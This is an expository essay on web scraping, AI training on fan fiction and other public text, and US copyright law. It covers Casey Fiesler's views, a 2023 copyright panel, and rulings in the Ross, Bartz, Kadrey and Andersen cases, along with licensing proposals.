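Blocking all scrapers would hurt many people besides AI companies. Search engines, archives and researchers depend on scraping, which is why AO3 did not try to block it all. Journalists also collect posts to expose propaganda campaigns. Researchers may need to scrape a platform to study the harm it does, since its owner has little reason to help them. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union went to court to protect researchers who test websites for discrimination, which can involve breaking the sites' terms of service. Fiesler and colleagues suggest that such research may do more good than harm.

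AI companies' demand for text has already made it harder for researchers to collect data from platforms. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2025) write in *Web scraping for research* that platforms have greatly restricted access to their data as it has become more valuable. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they predicted that researchers would scrape more as a result.

Fiesler shares much of this concern. Fiesler and Proferes wrote that barring researchers from public data altogether would be as bad as letting them use it without considering ethics. In Thunder 1320's *Scientists Are “Listening” to Our Tweets*, Fiesler calls research "one of the less harmful things that could happen with a tweet".

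Defenders of AI training add that nobody could ask every author on the web for permission, since many are anonymous, unreachable or dead. They also argue that a law requiring permission would favour companies that own a platform or can pay for a deal like Reddit's over universities and small developers. The second argument is better, because the difficulty of asking everyone doesn't show that a company may use everything, and the company could still respect the objections of those who have made them.

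Fiesler's attention to context helps separate these uses from commercial training. A search engine sends readers to the writer's page, and an archive usually keeps a post together with its address and date. A language model generally does neither, and the company sells access to it. But not all the contextual factors count against the AI company. Researchers, rather than an AI company, trained facial recognition on transition videos. And a journalist who quotes a tweet or a piece of fan fiction can expose its author more than training does.

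Purpose is the hardest factor to apply. Many of Fiesler's respondents said that whether they would agree depended on what the study was about. A researcher can explain that in a few sentences, and a user can then decide whether to take part. The maker of a general-purpose model can't say in advance whether it will be used to write cover letters, imitate a poster's style or help a scammer. *The Great Scrape* similarly objects that scrapers take personal data for unspecified purposes.

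Fiesler accepts that judging by context yields no formula. A researcher planning one study can work without one, but a crawler must have a rule before it loads a page. That rule could at least specify a purpose. Very few sites' rules did so in 2017, but Google, for example, now lets site owners keep their pages in its search results and opt out of having them used to train its Gemini models. Limiting a dataset to one purpose is harder after its release. Van Strien offered the Bluesky posts for research, but anyone who downloaded them that day could have used them to train a commercial chatbot.

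## Copyright lawsuits and fair use

On the closing panel of the Silicon Flatirons copyright conference on 6 October 2023, Fiesler argued that copyright is strong online because powerful companies made it so, and that other people turn to it because little else works. As an example, Fiesler said that YouTube has Content ID, its system for automatically spotting copyrighted material in uploads, because it needs to keep Universal Music happy.

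Fiesler then described what happened to a friend, a creator with a large following on TikTok and Instagram but no Facebook page. Someone was reposting all of the friend's videos on a Facebook page whose 100,000 followers thought it was hers. The person behind the page offered to hand it over and become her social media manager. The friend tried for a long time to get Facebook to remove the page for impersonation. Fiesler told her to send a DMCA notice, and the page was gone within hours.

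US law explains the difference. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. In copyright cases, the DMCA protects platforms from damages only if they act promptly on notices. Facebook therefore risked little by ignoring a complaint about impersonation, but could have faced a damages claim for ignoring one about copyright. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told the panel that Section 230 had allowed almost no other internet law to develop, so copyright was "the only kind of muscle that's been exercised."

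Fiesler saw the same imbalance of power in the fight over generative AI, where the lawsuits getting attention came from Getty Images, a stock photo company, and from famous authors rather than independent artists. Her point about attention is fair, but independent artists had also sued early. Three of them, led by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, brought a class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. An audience member from the Concept Art Association reminded the panel that concept artists were among the first to sue.

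Large companies have since sued too, including Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal, which are suing the image generator Midjourney, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Independent artists also still sue. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a Los Angeles 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta in 2026 but allowed the artist to fix its problems.

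Michael Fricklas, the chief legal officer of Advance, which owns the Condé Nast magazines, agreed that the early internet cases mostly concerned big companies. But Fricklas thought this was changing because, now that everybody is a creator, ordinary people also see the threat of having their work taken.

### Problems copyright was not built for

The DMCA notice worked for Fiesler's friend because she had made the videos. Someone who only appears in a video usually has no copyright in it. Sarah Jeong, an editor at The Verge, gave the panel the example of Cindy Garcia, an actor who received death threats after filmmakers tricked her into appearing in an anti-Islamic film. Garcia wanted the film off YouTube for her safety, but the law she could use was copyright, which depended on who owned the performance. She sued Google for infringement and lost.

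Fiesler doubted that copyright could deal with privacy, bias or misinformation. When the moderator asked whether copyright could help make people care where information comes from, according to the transcript, Fiesler replied that "this is one of the examples of where it does", but then questioned whether copyright provides the tools for such problems at all. The transcript alone can't confirm it, but the transcriber may have misheard "doesn't", since Goodman soon agreed with what she took to be Fiesler's point, that copyright would not solve this problem.

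Fiesler was clearer about the risk of writing laws only for AI. Members of Congress complained at hearings about what happens to social media data, yet the United States had almost no meaningful federal privacy law. Fiesler feared a patchwork of AI rules that left the same problems unaddressed elsewhere. For example, a law might stop a company from training a chatbot on someone's posts about an illness but let a data broker sell those posts to an insurer.

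When asked to name one piece of legislation, Fiesler chose to build on the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. Fiesler liked that it treated AI as a matter of human rights, but noted that no one can act on a right until someone violates it. In the meantime, Fiesler expected much of the regulation to come from the states and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

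Amanda Levendowski was less ready to give up on copyright. She agreed that it exists to promote progress in the arts and sciences, not social justice, but she thought creative lawyers could use it as a powerful tool against some privacy problems, such as face recognition. She also proposed making public benefit a fifth fair use factor and requiring courts to weigh public harms against it. Her example was the case that established Google's image search as fair use. The images were pirated nude photographs, and the court did not consider how the search engine affected the women's privacy and dignity.

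### Lawful and still wrong

The panel also included one of Fiesler's few direct comments on fan fiction as training data. Fiesler disclosed membership of the OTW's legal committee and declined to speak for the organisation. Fiesler said that many fan writers were very upset because AI training broke their norms about credit and money, even though fan fiction itself depends on fair use. In Fiesler's account, a company had taken "free labor that was given with love" and built a commercial product that did not credit the writers or necessarily benefit them.

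Fiesler thought such writers would say that the training doesn't feel right, rather than argue that it isn't fair use. Fiesler observed that most people don't know the four factors of fair use but do have a sense of what is fair. Some people in AI ethics consider the technology inherently unethical because companies built it without consent, credit or compensation. Fiesler did not know whether this was the prevailing opinion, but called it "a very legitimate way of thinking about it". A ruling in the company's favor would not change anyone's mind about the ethics.

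As Levendowski pointed out on the same panel, fair use doesn't depend on consent or credit, so a fair use ruling wouldn't mean that fans were wrong to want them.

Goodman replied that "ethics doesn't really have bite". Fiesler had already suggested that public pressure could give it some, because if enough people criticise a technology loudly, a company may start to advertise its model as "ethically sourced", much as food companies advertise organic produce. This would work only if customers cared enough to choose that model over a better or cheaper one. Goodman preferred "big judgments that focus the mind", and AI companies have since faced at least one very large bill.

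### What the courts have decided

The main rulings all came after the panel, although Fricklas mentioned an early stage of one of the cases. Judge Stephanos Bibas had just sent a dispute over Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to a jury, partly because the effect on the market was so hard to assess. In February 2025 he changed his mind and rejected the fair use defence without a trial. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed.

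Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. Judge Bibas found that the copying of 2,243 headnotes was so plain that no reasonable juror could disagree.

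Writing for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms switched.

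The decision leaves open how fair use applies to generative AI, because Ross's system returned only passages from public court opinions and wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed with its source more directly than chatbots do. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, where authors and artists have brought many of the best-known suits.

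Even so, groups on both sides of the fair use debate responded as if the ruling might matter for generative AI. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) makes that connection for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that generally favours broad fair use, objected to both parts of the decision in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). On 2 December, the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026).

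Two rulings in San Francisco in June 2025 concerned chatbots. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because the purpose was so different from that of the books themselves. He held that buying and scanning printed books was also fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not, regardless of how Anthropic later used them. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Alsup didn't rule on that.

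Anthropic settled the lawsuit. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval in July 2026 to a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that owners had claimed about 91% of the books. The money compensates for piracy, not for training as such. A settlement sets no precedent, so Alsup's view of training remains one trial judge's opinion, which no appeals court has reviewed. Two law firms have appealed, but only over who gets a share of the legal fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

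Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. Thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, meaning that it gave the books a new purpose, but considered market harm more important. He reasoned that a model that can produce endless competing books may reduce demand for the originals even if it copies none of their sentences. He thought this theory, known as market dilution, would often win, but the authors had offered almost no evidence for it. The ruling bound only those 13 authors and did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

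The two judges disagreed about dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well could produce competing books. Chhabria found the comparison inapt because teaching a child doesn't let one person flood a market. Chhabria seems right that scale matters, but copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. Alsup could fairly reply that a new romance novel doesn't infringe an old one by drawing away its readers.

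*Andersen v. Stability AI*, the independent artists' case, has moved slowly. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main infringement claims proceed, finding it plausible that the image generator Stable Diffusion relies on copies or protected elements of the artists' works when it runs. He was ruling on the artists' allegations, not on what they had proved, and he did not decide fair use. In September 2026 Orrick granted the artists' request for more time. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new hearing date as 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued.

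A model's output may matter as much as its training data. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue.

### One fan story under the four factors

Suppose a writer in Ohio uses a pseudonym to post a 10,000-word story about two television characters on AO3, where anyone can read it for free without logging in. A crawler copies the story, and an AI company uses it to train a commercial chatbot. No ruling described here covers such a case. The analysis below is based on those rulings, but it is independent and represents neither settled law nor Fiesler's view.

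**Purpose and character.** The company makes money from the chatbot, which counts against it. But both San Francisco judges found training a language model highly transformative, and that would probably weigh more. The company's position would be weaker if it had trained a tool specifically to write fan fiction for the same readers, because it would then be more like Ross.

The nature of the work favours the writer because copyright strongly protects fiction, though this factor rarely decides a case. That protection covers only what the writer added, since the two characters belong to someone else.

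The company copied the whole story. Courts accept complete copying when the purpose requires it, and both judges thought training did. The amount used could still count against the company if the chatbot repeated long passages.

The writer's case is weakest on market effect, because the story was free and there are no sales to lose. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences, since every fair use deprives the owner of a fee they might have charged, but Bibas counted a potential market for training data in the Westlaw case. Dilution is the writer's best argument, but AI stories that crowd AO3 would mostly take away readers and comments, and courts measure this factor in money. A writer who planned to change the characters' names and sell the story as a novel would have a better claim.

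The company would probably win under either San Francisco judge's reasoning, though where it got the story might matter. Alsup treated a pirated library as a separate wrong, so a company that used the unauthorised 2025 Hugging Face upload might be at greater legal risk than one that crawled AO3 itself. But a court might see little similarity between a pirated book and a story that anyone could read for free.

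The result of a fair use case has little to do with how much the writer minds the scraping. Fan fiction has almost no market for the law to protect, because its community's norms treat it as a gift.

### Winning might not pay

Even if the training was not fair use, an American writer must normally register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing, although copyright begins as soon as the work is written down. In *Andersen*, a few weeks after Fiesler's panel, Orrick dismissed the original copyright claims of two of the three plaintiffs, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, because they had not registered their works.

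An author who wins can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. But statutory damages and repayment of legal fees are generally available only if the author registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. A fan who learns of the scraping years later can still register and sue, but only for actual losses and any of the company's profits that came from the story. The losses on a free story are close to zero, and the profits from one text among billions would be tiny and hard to prove, so a lawyer would have little reason to take the case for a share of the winnings.

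The *Bartz* settlement was similarly limited to books that had an ISBN or an Amazon equivalent and that their owners had registered in time. A fan story typically has no such number and isn't registered. Registering every story would be expensive for a prolific writer, and suing would usually mean giving a real name, which many fan writers have good reasons to keep private.

One possible way around registration is to sue over the removal of copyright management information, such as an author's name or a work's title. US law separately forbids this, and courts generally don't require registration for such a claim. A writer might bring one against a company whose scraper strips the username from a story, but would have to show that the company knew or had reason to know that the removal would encourage or hide infringement. The 3D artist who sued Meta relied on this law, and the judge dismissed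 that claim.

A DMCA notice doesn't require copyright registration, which is why it helped Fiesler's friend so quickly. It works against copies that a platform hosts, such as a reposted video or an uploaded dataset, but it gives the fan writer no practical way to remove a story from a trained model. Copyright therefore leaves the writer with almost no remedy against a company that trained on the story.

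### Stronger copyright or licences

One response is to strengthen copyright so that AI companies must get permission. This could easily hurt the people it is meant to help, since a court that narrowed fair use for AI companies might narrow it for fan writers too. Goodman warned that both "little creators" and Disney have abused copyright. Levendowski argued that developers may need fair use to correct racial, gender and disability biases in AI systems, because the works they have permission to use don't always include the material needed. Jeong added that if anyone gained a monopoly over data, copyright law would be part of the reason.

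Fricklas argued for licensing, saying that when a legal right exists, markets find ways to sell it in bulk, "even vast bulk". Examples include the Copyright Clearance Center for print, ASCAP and BMI for composers, and Getty Images and Shutterstock for photographs. An AI company would deal with a few dozen such bodies instead of millions of authors. Fricklas also preferred licence fees to government support for journalism, because a government that pays reporters can threaten to stop paying them.

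Jeong was not convinced that government involvement was so dangerous. The federal government already plays a large part in how streaming royalties work, and people aren't alarmed by it. She thought a tax on AI companies to fund news and art deserved serious consideration.

The *Bartz* settlement supports Fricklas's argument. A company paid a very large sum and stayed in business, and rightsholders claimed 91% of the books, which suggests that finding rightsholders is less hopeless than AI companies often say. But the settlement covered registered books, many of which had publishers, and these are far easier to trace than fan stories written under pseudonyms.

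The sums would also be small for most people. $1.5 billion divided among three billion web pages comes to 50 cents a page. A company negotiating licences would pay much more for a newspaper archive or a stock photo library, because the owner can withhold the whole collection, while an individual writer's refusal makes no difference to the company. Fiesler did not take a side on licensing at the panel, but if the argument about power is right, the owners of large collections would probably be paid first.

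Licences create a further problem for fan writers, because taking the money would break their own rule against profiting from fan works. It could also weaken their legal position, since a story that earns licence fees is no longer clearly noncommercial. The television company that owns the original show might then ask for the fees, or ask the writer to take the story down. Fan writers asked for consent rather than payment, and a collective licence that pays everyone and lets nobody refuse would not give them that.
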